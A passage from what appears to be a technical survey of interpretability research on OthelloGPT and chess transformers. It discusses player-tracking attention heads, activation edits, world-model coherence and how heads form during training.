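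None of these experiments changes a mine head or a yours head directly. The closest evidence concerns empty squares. The first-layer heads mark a played square by writing away from its "empty" direction, and adding that direction makes the model treat the square as free. The model therefore seems to use the information these heads write about which squares are occupied. But uniform attention would be enough to collect that information, so this doesn't show that the model needs separate heads for each player.

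### Editing one layer at a time

Li and colleagues expected that editing a single layer would fail. They changed only the activations at the latest move, so heads in later layers could still read the original board from the activations at earlier moves. In one example, they changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit in the following layers, the change persisted. Editing five layers in a row gave the best results.

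Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the residual stream, or that the model may repair its computation after an intervention. Mine and yours heads could do some of this repair. If they copy colours from earlier positions, as in the proposed previous color circuit, they would restore the original colour after a single edit. Such a repair would be indirect evidence that the model uses those heads, but the experiments don't show which component made the correction.

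Hazineh and colleagues did get results by editing one layer at a time. They ran the model after each of two possible next moves in the same game. They then edited the activations for one move until those activations matched the board produced by the other, and measured how similar the two sets of predictions became. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the board could be decoded there with probes at nearly perfect accuracy.

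The two approaches also measure success differently, so a single-layer edit could look successful on one measure and not the other. Cosine similarity between predictions can improve when an edit has only part of the intended effect, but the error count falls only when the right moves reach the top $N$.

This may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about late games. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked less well late in the game and suggested that the model might rely on surface statistics then instead of the board. But when Nanda and colleagues edited several layers, the edits still worked well after move 30. The model evidently still uses the board at that stage, even if changing one layer is no longer enough to alter its predictions.

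### The test on the one-layer model

Hazineh and colleagues ran the same test on their smaller models. Edits worked in a model with four layers and one head per layer, much as they did in the full model, but they didn't work in the one-layer model. They concluded that the one-layer model contains a linear representation of the board but doesn't use it to choose moves.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the test, for a reason that comes from the architecture and is not a published result. The probe reads the activations after the whole layer has run, so the edit comes after the MLP. In a one-layer model, only the output matrix $W_U$ remains (apart from layer normalisation). If $x$ is the activation and the edit adds $\alpha p$, the scores for the possible moves become

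$$W_U(x + \alpha p) = W_U x + \alpha W_U p .$$

The edit adds the same amount to each move's score, whatever the rest of the board looks like. But whether changing a disc makes a move legal depends on the other discs. For example, suppose C1 is empty, along with its neighbours D1, D2 and C2. A move there can capture discs only along the row through B1 and A1, or along the diagonal through B2 and A3. Here are four ways to fill those squares:

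| Board | B1 | A1 | B2 | A3 | Is C1 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yours | mine | mine | yours | yes, along the row |
| 2 | mine | yours | yours | mine | yes, along the diagonal |
| 3 | yours | yours | mine | mine | no |
| 4 | mine | mine | yours | yours | no |

Across boards 1 and 2, each square is "mine" once and "yours" once, and the same is true across boards 3 and 4. If the score for C1 is a weighted sum of the squares' states, the two legal boards therefore have the same total score as the two illegal ones. This means both legal boards can't be above a cut-off while both illegal boards are below it, so a linear output step can't compute legality from the board.

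The one-layer model must do most of this computation in its MLP. The edit comes after the MLP has added its move predictions to the residual stream, so changing the board information there leaves those predictions largely unchanged. The test would therefore fail in the same way whether or not the MLP had used the players' moves.

In the eight-layer model, edits after the last layer also fail when only the output step remains, even though edits to earlier layers show that this model uses the board. In the four-layer model, at least one MLP still follows an edit made after any of the first three layers. The difference between the one-layer and four-layer models could therefore come from where the researchers were able to make the edit.

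Hazineh and colleagues may still be right in the narrower sense that the one-layer model never works out the board first and then chooses moves from it. This is possible because some of the ownership information that a probe finds after the layer could come from the MLP itself, and no later MLP can use it. The MLP could still use the record of who played where, which it receives directly from the heads.

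### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to edit the activations between the attention heads and the MLP. One could train a probe there to identify who *placed* the disc on each square, then add the direction for the other player and see whether the predicted moves change. The probe should target placement because the heads of a one-layer model can't compute flips. The best test cases would be squares where the disc still belongs to the player who placed it, because the expected change in legal moves is clear.

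Another option is to ablate one head at a time by replacing its output with that head's average output over many inputs. Kadem and Zheng note that this is less likely to produce activations that never normally occur than setting the output to zero. For a one-layer Othello model, the average should be taken separately at each move number, because a head's normal output changes as the game gets longer.

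Removing one head at a time could miss an effect if several heads do the same job, which is quite possible since all eight reportedly alternate between the players. It would make sense to remove all the mine heads together, then all the yours heads, and compare each result with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

Ablating a head also removes everything else it writes, such as which squares are occupied. To test only the separation of players, one could make the attention uniform and leave the OV circuits unchanged, as in the test suggested for the tic-tac-toe model. A stronger test would shift every head's pattern by one step, so that mine heads attend to the opponent's moves and yours heads to the current player's. If the MLP relies on this separation, the model should start to predict moves that are legal only for the other player. If it still predicts legal moves for the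 right player, it probably doesn't use the stripes to tell the players apart.

These are all small experiments, but no published results seem to exist for any of them on a one-layer Othello model.

### Legal moves without a finished board

Singh and colleagues summarize the usual account of OthelloGPT as a two-step procedure in which the model first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. If the model worked only this way, it should always finish representing the board before it finishes predicting the moves.

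Nanda and colleagues tested whether the board or the legal moves could be read from an earlier layer of the 8-layer model. For each position, they found the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the output matrix to the activations after each layer and found the first layer at which the top $N$ predictions were exactly the $N$ legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

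Requiring every square to be right could make the board seem to appear later than it does. One looser test required only 90% of the squares to be right, and another checked only the squares that make each legal move possible. With these tests, legal moves still often appeared before the board late in games.

Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a model can do well with much less information. If five of the six remaining squares are legal, a model that knows only which squares are empty has to rule out just one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model might combine the empty squares with simple features, such as whether a square is on the edge or surrounded by one player's discs. But their late-game edits worked, so these shortcuts can't have entirely replaced the model's representation of the board. The model may use both, or it may form an initial prediction in the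 early layers and correct it in later ones.

The bachelor's project that scored every head also tested the model when the last MLP received only two parts of its usual input, the output of the first layer and the output of the last layer's heads. On 1,024 games, the share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, or from about 4 to 37 in some 60,000 predictions. The F1 score, a stricter measure that covers all legal moves, fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

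The experiment shows that the last MLP can get most of what it needs from layers 2 to 7 through the last layer's heads. Those heads still received the full output of layer 7, which they can read at the current position as well as at earlier ones. The result therefore doesn't show that layers 2 to 7 hardly matter or that the model can do without the board.

This may help explain why Hazineh and colleagues' edits after the seventh layer had no effect. If they edited only the latest position, as Li and colleagues did, the last layer's heads could still bring in unedited information from earlier moves. Ablating those heads by type would show which types carry it.

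Li and colleagues (2025) call a world model *causally complete* if it fully determines the network's output. The edits show that OthelloGPT's board representation has a causal effect, but the late-game results make it unlikely that the representation is causally complete. Li and colleagues accept that OthelloGPT also relies on brittle heuristics.

### How reliable is the learned board?

Edits show that the model uses its board, but not how reliable that board is across all possible games. Vafa et al. (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the world models inside such networks are much less coherent than standard tests suggest. They compare a model's behaviour after different sequences of moves, without looking at its activations.

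MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about this work, describes the two tests. *Sequence compression* checks whether the model treats two games that lead to the same state alike. *Sequence distinction* checks whether it can distinguish games that lead to different states. Two sequences count as equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both.

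For distinction, precision measures how many of the differences the model finds are real, and recall measures how many of the real differences it finds. A perfect model would score 1 throughout. The results in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* depend heavily on the training games:

| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
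| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The general conclusion about incoherent world models applies to the tournament model but hardly at all to the standard OthelloGPT. Cao and colleagues describe the tournament model as fragile. It can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board, and replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid.

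In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later paper by Vafa and others, models reconstructed boards that were often wrong but usually had the correct set of legal moves. This is consistent with the successful edits, because a model can use information about individual discs to predict moves and still generalize mainly according to which moves are legal.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the board representation is robust. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. They then learned a linear map from one model's final-layer features to another's. The features matched closely, with a reported accuracy of up to 99% even when the method wasn't told which features corresponded.

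They consider this stronger evidence than earlier probing results because it doesn't depend on a probe trained to find a particular board. But agreement between the models doesn't show which features they share. All seven learned the same task from the same games, so the shared features could also be ones for legal moves or useful shortcuts. The comparison also doesn't test whether the models use these features.

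Yuan and Søgaard's models did much worse when they had to produce two moves. Without earlier training on language, their error rates were 2.8% to 5.5% on random games and 21.9% to 28.1% on tournament games. If each move failed independently at the one-move rate, the error rate on random games would have been below about 0.2%. Very accurate next-move prediction therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on a slightly different task.

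Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far OthelloGPT's activations after the fifth layer moved from one turn to the next. They compared the four turns starting with the suspect move to the four before it. The activations tended to move less after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better with moves that captured nothing (76%) than with moves onto occupied squares (60%). The activations therefore carry some sign of a broken rule, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the model uses it.

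The strongest evidence for scepticism comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and tested each against an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest version of this opponent succeeded in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games. The models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests, so even rare errors can be easy to find for an opponent that looks for them.

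Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board state found by a probe has no causal role in most of their models. An opponent that tried to confuse the probe was often less effective than one playing at random. The direction that would most improve the probe's answer was also almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the move prediction.

But their probes read the last layer, which raises the same problem as the one-layer Othello test. The model may already have used the board in earlier layers, and the output step may then read the finished moves from other directions. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) also points to a causal role in chess. Its edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves.

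Some of Balogh and Jelasity's models also broke down abruptly once a game became longer than any in the training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack a board representation independent of game length. If the models use learned positional embeddings, as GPT-2 does, there may be a more specific cause. Training would never have adjusted the embeddings for positions beyond the longest training game. Any head that used positional embeddings to tell the players apart would fail at those positions, even if the rest of the model could still work out the board.

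In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) looked outside board games and found that in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, good performance and decodable information can also coexist with a poor model of how the world changes.

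## When in training do such attention patterns form, and why?

No published study seems to have tracked mine and yours heads through the training of an Othello or chess model. The closest is the AlphaToe timeline, which covers one head in one run. The rest of the evidence comes from theory and from other tasks in which researchers have watched attention patterns form.

Two chess studies followed models through training but didn't track attention heads, so they don't show when any head acquired its pattern. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how a chess transformer learned to choose a piece in one puzzle. Its probabilities were roughly uniform at first, then concentrated on its own side's pieces, and only later settled on the right knight. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarizes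 work by McGrath and colleagues (2022), who trained probes for chess concepts on AlphaZero at many points in its training. The probes detected the "bishop pair" most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

### How to watch a head form

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) demonstrates a suitable method on a language model. The researchers picked a head from the finished model and measured it at earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, the head put 0.9% of its attention on its target at step 2,000 and 84.9% at step 3,000. That share fell to 69.2% at step 5,000 and ended at 93.4%. This method misses heads that lose a clear early pattern, so an Othello study should calculate the even-odd score of every head at every checkpoint.

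Chawla and colleagues have released checkpoints of their 8-layer Othello models from epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250. Even the first may be too late to show the attention heads forming, because an epoch is 20 million games for a model trained on one type of game. The six-layer model in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* learned to represent the board after training on only 5.12 million games in total. Observing the heads as they form would probably require training a new model and saving its weights every few hundred steps.

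### A one-layer model that learns in jumps

The closest match in architecture comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Their model has one layer and eight heads, like the Othello model with striped attention, but a narrower residual stream of 128 numbers. It reads sequences of 32 bits. The first 16 are random, and each of the other 16 depends on three of the first 16:

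$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{16} T_{ij}\,x_j\Big) \bmod 2$$

Here $T$ is a table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. For example, if row 5 has ones in columns 2, 7 and 11, the fifth output bit is 1 when an odd number of those three input bits are 1. The table stays the same throughout a training run, but it is not part of the model's input. The model has to learn which three positions matter for each output bit, and a head that has learned them attends only to those three.

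The model's total loss stayed on long plateaus and then dropped suddenly. When Baherwani and colleagues split the loss by output bit, they found that the drops came from the model abruptly learning single rows of the table. In one drop they examined closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads fell sharply at the same time, and their attention changed from roughly even to patterns that together covered one row. They show the fall in entropy only for this drop, so it isn't clear whether the model uses two heads for every row. With different random starting weights, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

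Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the need to find the pattern was holding the model back. They added a constant to the attention scores wherever $T$ has a one, which pushed every head towards the right positions from the start. The model then learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight ones per row, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the added constant converged in under 1,000. So working out whether the sum is odd must be easy for the model once it attends to the right bits.

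One could run the same test on a one-layer Othello model by raising the attention scores at odd distances in some heads and at even distances in others from the first training step. If the model then learned legal moves much faster, finding the two players' moves would be the slow part of training. If it didn't, the slow part would more likely be learning to compute lines and flips in the MLP.

Extra heads consistently helped in the bit task, and even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads could solve it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads make it more likely that one succeeds. Extra layers didn't help, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps. A shallow model can therefore be easier to train when the task depends mainly on finding a fixed attention pattern.

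### Sparsity, length and the odd-even pattern

The difficulty depended on how many input bits there were and how many of them each output bit used. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any table. With 16, it struggled most when each row used about half of the bits. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each row used one bit or all of them.

The number of possible patterns is a plausible reason. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. But there are only 32 ways to choose one position out of 32, and one way to choose all 32.

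By this measure, "mine" and "yours" heads should be very hard to learn, since they select half of up to 59 positions, but the comparison is flawed in several ways.

The rows of the bit table are unrelated, so the model has to learn 16 separate patterns. An odd-even pattern follows one rule in every row, and a single direction in the positional embeddings can produce it. Training on any prediction in any game can therefore adjust the same few weights.

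The bit task also gives no partial credit. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. In Othello, attending even slightly more to one player's moves gives the MLP some information about who played where. The pattern never has to be exact, so mine and yours heads could form gradually.

A second task from Baherwani and colleagues is closer to Othello in that the correct pattern follows the same rule at every position. It uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers gave a four-layer model 16 successive rows generated by one of 256 rules. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When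 the researchers supplied the correct pattern, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

A full Othello game is about as long as sixteen rows of four cells (64 tokens), which puts it at the easy end of this range. The automaton results therefore also make a gradual start more plausible, although the task requires the model to infer a rule as well as find a pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues warn that content-dependent attention patterns may behave differently from the positional ones in their synthetic tasks. First-layer "mine" and "yours" heads seem to be mainly positional, so this warning applies less to them than to most heads in language models. The effect of the starting weights may also carry over from the synthetic tasks, so the heads of a one-layer Othello model could form at different times in different runs.

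### What happens in language models

The best-known example of attention forming suddenly is the *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of B. This takes at least two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must record at each position which token came before. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short window of training, when the model also becomes much better at using its context.

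Later work shows that attention heads in language models can form early or late in training, and suddenly or gradually. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task a prompt illustrates, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked heads that fetch information from earlier in a text. In one training run of the model OLMo-2, their number stayed at about 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold.

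Baherwani and colleagues also used Pythia to test whether attention patterns limit the learning of a skill. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten sets of starting weights for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely within each size.

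In models that learned the task, the probability of the correct token jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump and inserted them into the one before it, leaving the earlier model's weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Two of these heads had spread their attention roughly evenly before the jump, but afterwards one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

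The earlier model must therefore already have had most of the rest of the mechanism. But neighbouring checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the test shows only that attention was the last part to develop, not that it was the slowest throughout training. The researchers also selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads selected for different prompts of the same kind overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets.

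### Why attention can lag behind the output

The equations for a head suggest why attention might start slowly. Let $o_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be what the head copies from position $j$, let $h_i$ be its output at position $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at that position with respect to $h_i$. The gradient for an attention score is then

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; g\cdot(o_j - h_i).$$

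Training changes the score for position $j$ only if the information there differs from the head's current average in a way that affects the loss. Early in training, the rest of the model has not yet learned to use that information, so $g$ contains little information about where the head should attend.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a very small transformer with one attention head, no positional encoding and a linear output layer. The transformer's task is to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol. If the output layer has the same weight for every symbol, $o_j$ and $h_i$ have the same effect on the output, and the gradient for every attention score is zero.

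When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the attention and the output layer together, the output weight for the target symbol moved away from the others first. In an experiment with 50 symbols, attention began to move noticeably at step 31 and was nearly fully concentrated by step 127. They proved that the model can learn the task with one update to the output layer, then one to the attention, and then further training of the output layer. The model fails for at least one target symbol if it starts from uniform attention, gets one attention update, and then trains only the output layer. Training only the attention or only the output layer also fails.

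The researchers tried the successful schedule on six tasks, and it matched ordinary training on five. In the exception, a four-head model had to detect whether a string contained both of two given symbols. Ordinary training reached 99% accuracy, the three-stage schedule 93%, and training only the attention 94%. The researchers suggest that with several heads, some may start with useful output weights by chance, so attention can begin learning immediately. The same could happen in an eight-head Othello model, so the theorem is a less reliable guide to that model than to a one-head model.

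Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, found a similar order in a more realistic setting. They analysed transformers with one or more layers, no MLPs and very small starting weights, trained on ordinary text. Early in training, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices roughly in proportion to the square of that number, and the weights that determine attention roughly in proportion to its fourth power. The output matrix therefore gets a long head start, during which it learns which tokens tend to follow which. The proof covers only a short initial period of gradient descent on the full dataset.

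If the same order holds in Othello, a one-layer model would first learn which moves tend to follow the latest one. It would then learn to avoid occupied squares, which requires only uniform attention. Its heads would begin to separate the players only after the MLP had started to use information about who played where. This order is a prediction from the theory, not an observation, but AlphaToe also learned to avoid repeated moves before it separated the players.

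### A threshold in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, offer a theory of why a pattern might appear suddenly. Their model has one layer and one head, and it learns to output the previous token at every position. They ask which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a built-in preference for small weights. The symmetry of the task reduces the possible patterns to a mixture,

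$$A = (1-b)\,U + b\,C,$$

where $U$ spreads attention evenly over all $L$ positions and $C$ puts all of it on the previous one. The question is then how the best value of $b$ depends on the amount of data.

Ordinary softmax attention has two competing solutions, one close to even attention and one close to copying. The first is better for small datasets, but as the dataset grows, the second overtakes it and the best value of $b$ jumps. Physicists call this a *first-order phase transition*. In the experiments, the jump came at about 300 training sequences, and the loss fell abruptly. According to the theory, the data required grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$. Without the softmax, the copying pattern develops gradually.

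The theory is about the amount of data, not the time spent training. Each point on its curve is a separate model trained on a dataset of a different size, so the jump doesn't mean that a head forms at a particular training step. The theory also assumes that the model is extremely wide, receives the right answer at every position and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. An Othello model meets only the second condition, and only loosely, because the answer it receives at each position is one sampled next move.

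The target pattern differs too. To put 98% of its attention on one position out of 59, a head needs a score there about 8 higher than elsewhere, and this gap grows with sequence length. A gap of only about 4 is enough to spread 98% across every other position, whatever the length. Lavie and colleagues don't analyse patterns of the second kind, so their theory doesn't predict whether "mine" and "yours" heads would appear with a jump. Training one-layer Othello models on increasingly large sets of games would show whether they do.

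### How heads come to divide the work

None of these results explains why some heads would follow one player and some the other. In the closest one-layer example, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a model with two heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50.

The model learned to sort within about the first hundred steps. For a while, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss hardly changed. Then they divided the numbers between them, each handling separate ranges, and the loss fell further. A measure of the model's complexity also fell. The same division appeared without weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero, so weight decay isn't the cause.

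When the numbers in each training list were closer together, the heads again began to divide the range, but one later switched to suppressing the numbers that the other copied. If Othello heads develop similarly, they might first have overlapping preferences and later separate into mine and yours heads, and their final roles might depend on the mix of games. This is only an analogy, because the sorting heads divide tokens by value, whereas mine and yours heads divide them by position. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) also reports that heads gradually take on distinct roles, in a two-layer language model without MLPs.

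In deeper models, the order in which heads form can depend on which heads need others to work. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained a 24-layer transformer to follow chains of linked tokens. After 450 epochs of slow learning, an induction mechanism appeared abruptly. Heads in later layers then formed one after another, each reusing the earlier ones to follow the chain one step further. The heads of a one-layer model can't build on each other like this, so they don't have to form in a particular order. In the bit task, the order in which the model learned the rows did vary from run to run.

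### Why next-move training produces a board

OthelloGPT is trained only to predict the next move, yet probes can also find discs that don't affect that move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn explain this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by tracing where the training signal for each disc comes from.

Take the vector at one position after one of the layers. The loss at every position in the game sends a gradient back to the model's weights, and each path that this gradient follows belongs to one of three groups. In *direct learning*, the path goes through the chosen vector to the prediction at the same position. In *pre-caching*, it goes through the vector to a later prediction, because heads at later positions read from it. In *circuit sharing*, the path doesn't go through the vector at all. It can still change what the vector contains, because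 the model uses the same weights at every position. Together, these cover every path, so the total gradient is exactly their sum:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

A small task shows why pre-caching matters. The model reads ten random tokens, then predicts the tokens that most often came right after "A". To do this, it needs to mark each position where the previous token was "A", even though the mark doesn't help predict the next random token. Normally trained two-layer models got the first answer right about 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 76% when Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients for pre-caching.

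For Othello, they trained a six-layer model and fitted probes for the discs. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and order of games. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probe's reading towards its value in the finished model. They call the sum of these movements over training the *influence* of that part. They counted a disc as useful at a given moment if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence.

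| Source of the training signal | Useful discs | Other discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For discs that don't affect the next move, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learns them, mostly through circuit sharing and to a lesser extent through pre-caching. Discs that do affect the next move receive a stronger signal overall. Probes read them more accurately at every layer, and the gap widens in deeper layers. With pre-caching blocked, the myopic model described earlier represented the Othello board much less well.

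These results help explain why the fragile boards that Vafa and colleagues found were often wrong but usually allowed the right moves. Training puts less pressure on a model to learn the discs that don't affect the legal moves, so it makes more mistakes on them.

The measurements come from a single training run. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move. The balance may differ at the edges. The estimates also varied considerably from one point in the game to another.

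### What remains in a one-layer model

Nobody seems to have measured this decomposition in a one-layer model, so the argument here is theoretical. The layer's output at each position affects only the prediction at that position, because there is no later attention layer to carry it elsewhere. The pre-caching term is therefore exactly zero, and only direct learning and circuit sharing can shape the features that a probe finds after the layer.

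Heads at later positions do read the embeddings, so later predictions can help shape the part of a positional embedding that marks a move as odd or even.

If a disc doesn't affect the next move, a one-layer model can learn to represent it in the layer's output only through circuit sharing. For example, a disc on D3 may be irrelevant in one game, but the model uses the same weights to process D3 in other games where it determines whether a move is legal. A one-layer model should therefore represent useful discs better than others, which would be easy to check with the same definition of usefulness.

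Hazineh and colleagues found similar first-layer probe accuracy in models of different depths, even though only the deeper models could use pre-caching in that layer. This hints that pre-caching adds little to the first layer's representation of the board, and it may matter more in later layers. But the smallest model's single layer also has to finish the prediction, so stronger direct learning could be making up for the lack of pre-caching.

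A head in a one-layer model can learn to separate the players only if this improves the next prediction at the current position or at others that use the same weights. AlphaToe attends evenly in the early moves, which shows that sharing weights doesn't have to spread the pattern to every position. In Othello, disc ownership matters from the opening, so direct learning could produce stripes at almost every position.

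## Do chess, maze and other models develop comparable heads?

A chess model that receives a list of moves also develops heads that follow one player. Chess models that receive the board itself mostly develop heads that follow the ways pieces move, and maze models develop heads that follow the connections between cells. Much of this difference seems to come from the input. A list of moves leaves out who made each one, so the model has to infer it, whereas a board shows whose pieces are where.

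### Chess from a list of moves

Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, studied the heads of a model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained to predict human chess games. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and it receives two tokens per move: the square a piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the destination). A game in which White opens with a pawn, Black replies with a pawn and White brings out a knight looks like this:

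e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3

Othello's rule of odd and even distances fails here because the token at a given distance can belong to either player, depending on whether the next token is a source or a destination.

| Latest token | Next token | Mine | Steps back | Yours | Steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | White's source | e2, e4 | 3, 2 | e7, e5 | 1, 0 |
| g1 | White's destination | e2, e4, g1 | 4, 3, 0 | e7, e5 | 2, 1 |
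| f3 | Black's source | e7, e5 | 3, 2 | e2, e4, g1, f3 | 5, 4, 1, 0 |

The players now alternate with a period of four tokens instead of two. If $s_j$ is +1 for White's tokens and −1 for Black's, then

$$s_j = \sqrt2\,\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\big(j-\tfrac32\big)\Big),$$

and a mine head needs a score that grows with $s_{i+1}s_j$. The query uses $i+1$ because what matters is who plays the next token. Positional embeddings can represent this wave as easily as the odd-even one, so the task is only slightly harder than in Othello.

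Davis and Sukthankar ran the model on 1,000 games from the website Lichess, averaged the attention of all 144 heads, and sorted the resulting tables by eye. They found four common patterns.

| Pattern | Heads | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Big checkers | 20 | both tokens of one player's moves, either the current player's or the opponent's |
| Checkers | 3 | both players' earlier sources when the next token is a source, and earlier destinations when it is a destination |
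| Columns | 7 | only sources or only destinations, whatever comes next |
| Window pane | 7 | in the printed example, White's destinations when White is about to choose one, and otherwise everything about equally |

The big checkers heads are the counterparts of mine and yours heads, although Davis and Sukthankar don't count how many follow each player. Attention in the checkers heads alternates from one token to the next, exactly as in an Othello mine head, but in checkers notation this separates sources from destinations and mixes the two players, so the pattern has to be interpreted in light of the notation.

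The other patterns also have parallels. A columns head produces the vertical stripes we would expect if only the key depended on position. A window pane head spreads attention evenly until a particular kind of prediction comes up, much as head 1 of the tic-tac-toe model does until a win becomes possible.

Following one player's moves should be even more useful in chess than in Othello. A chess piece never changes sides, so apart from a few special moves such as castling, the last player to move onto a square owns the piece there until it leaves or the opponent captures it. A chess head still has to account for the order of moves, because the piece may have left since.

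### Where the chess heads are

The number of heads with one of the four common patterns varies widely between layers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 20 heads that follow a player in the big checkers model are in layers 5 and 6, and at most one is in the first layer. In the 8-layer OthelloGPT, by contrast, five of the eight first-layer heads follow a player. In both models, though, such heads are most common around the middle layers.

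The first layer of the chess model apparently has the positional information needed to collect a player's whole history. Two of its heads attend four tokens back, to the same player's previous source or destination, a rarer pattern that Davis and Sukthankar call a "backslash". So a first-layer head can use the four-token period, but hardly any use it to collect the whole history.

The averages cover only the first 20 tokens of each game, or five moves per player, and they hide any dependence on the board position. Three heads in the last layer have diffuse averages, which Davis and Sukthankar take as a sign that their attention varies with the state of the game. Because people tend to play the same few openings, a head that responds to particular squares could also look as if it were following positions in the sequence.

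Davis and Sukthankar applied the output matrix to the activations after each layer and found that by the ninth layer the result was already very similar to the final one (a median cosine similarity of 92%). They suggest that the patterned heads help select moves, since most of these heads come before that point. They didn't remove any heads to test this, so the suggestion rests only on the heads' depth, and much else happens in the same layers.

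They also did not study any shallow models. A one-layer chess model would have a problem that a one-layer Othello model doesn't, because a head that averages over past tokens mixes all the sources and destinations together and loses the information about which source belongs to which destination. A deeper model can combine the source and destination of each move in one layer and collect the combined moves in the next.

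### Chess from ordinary notation

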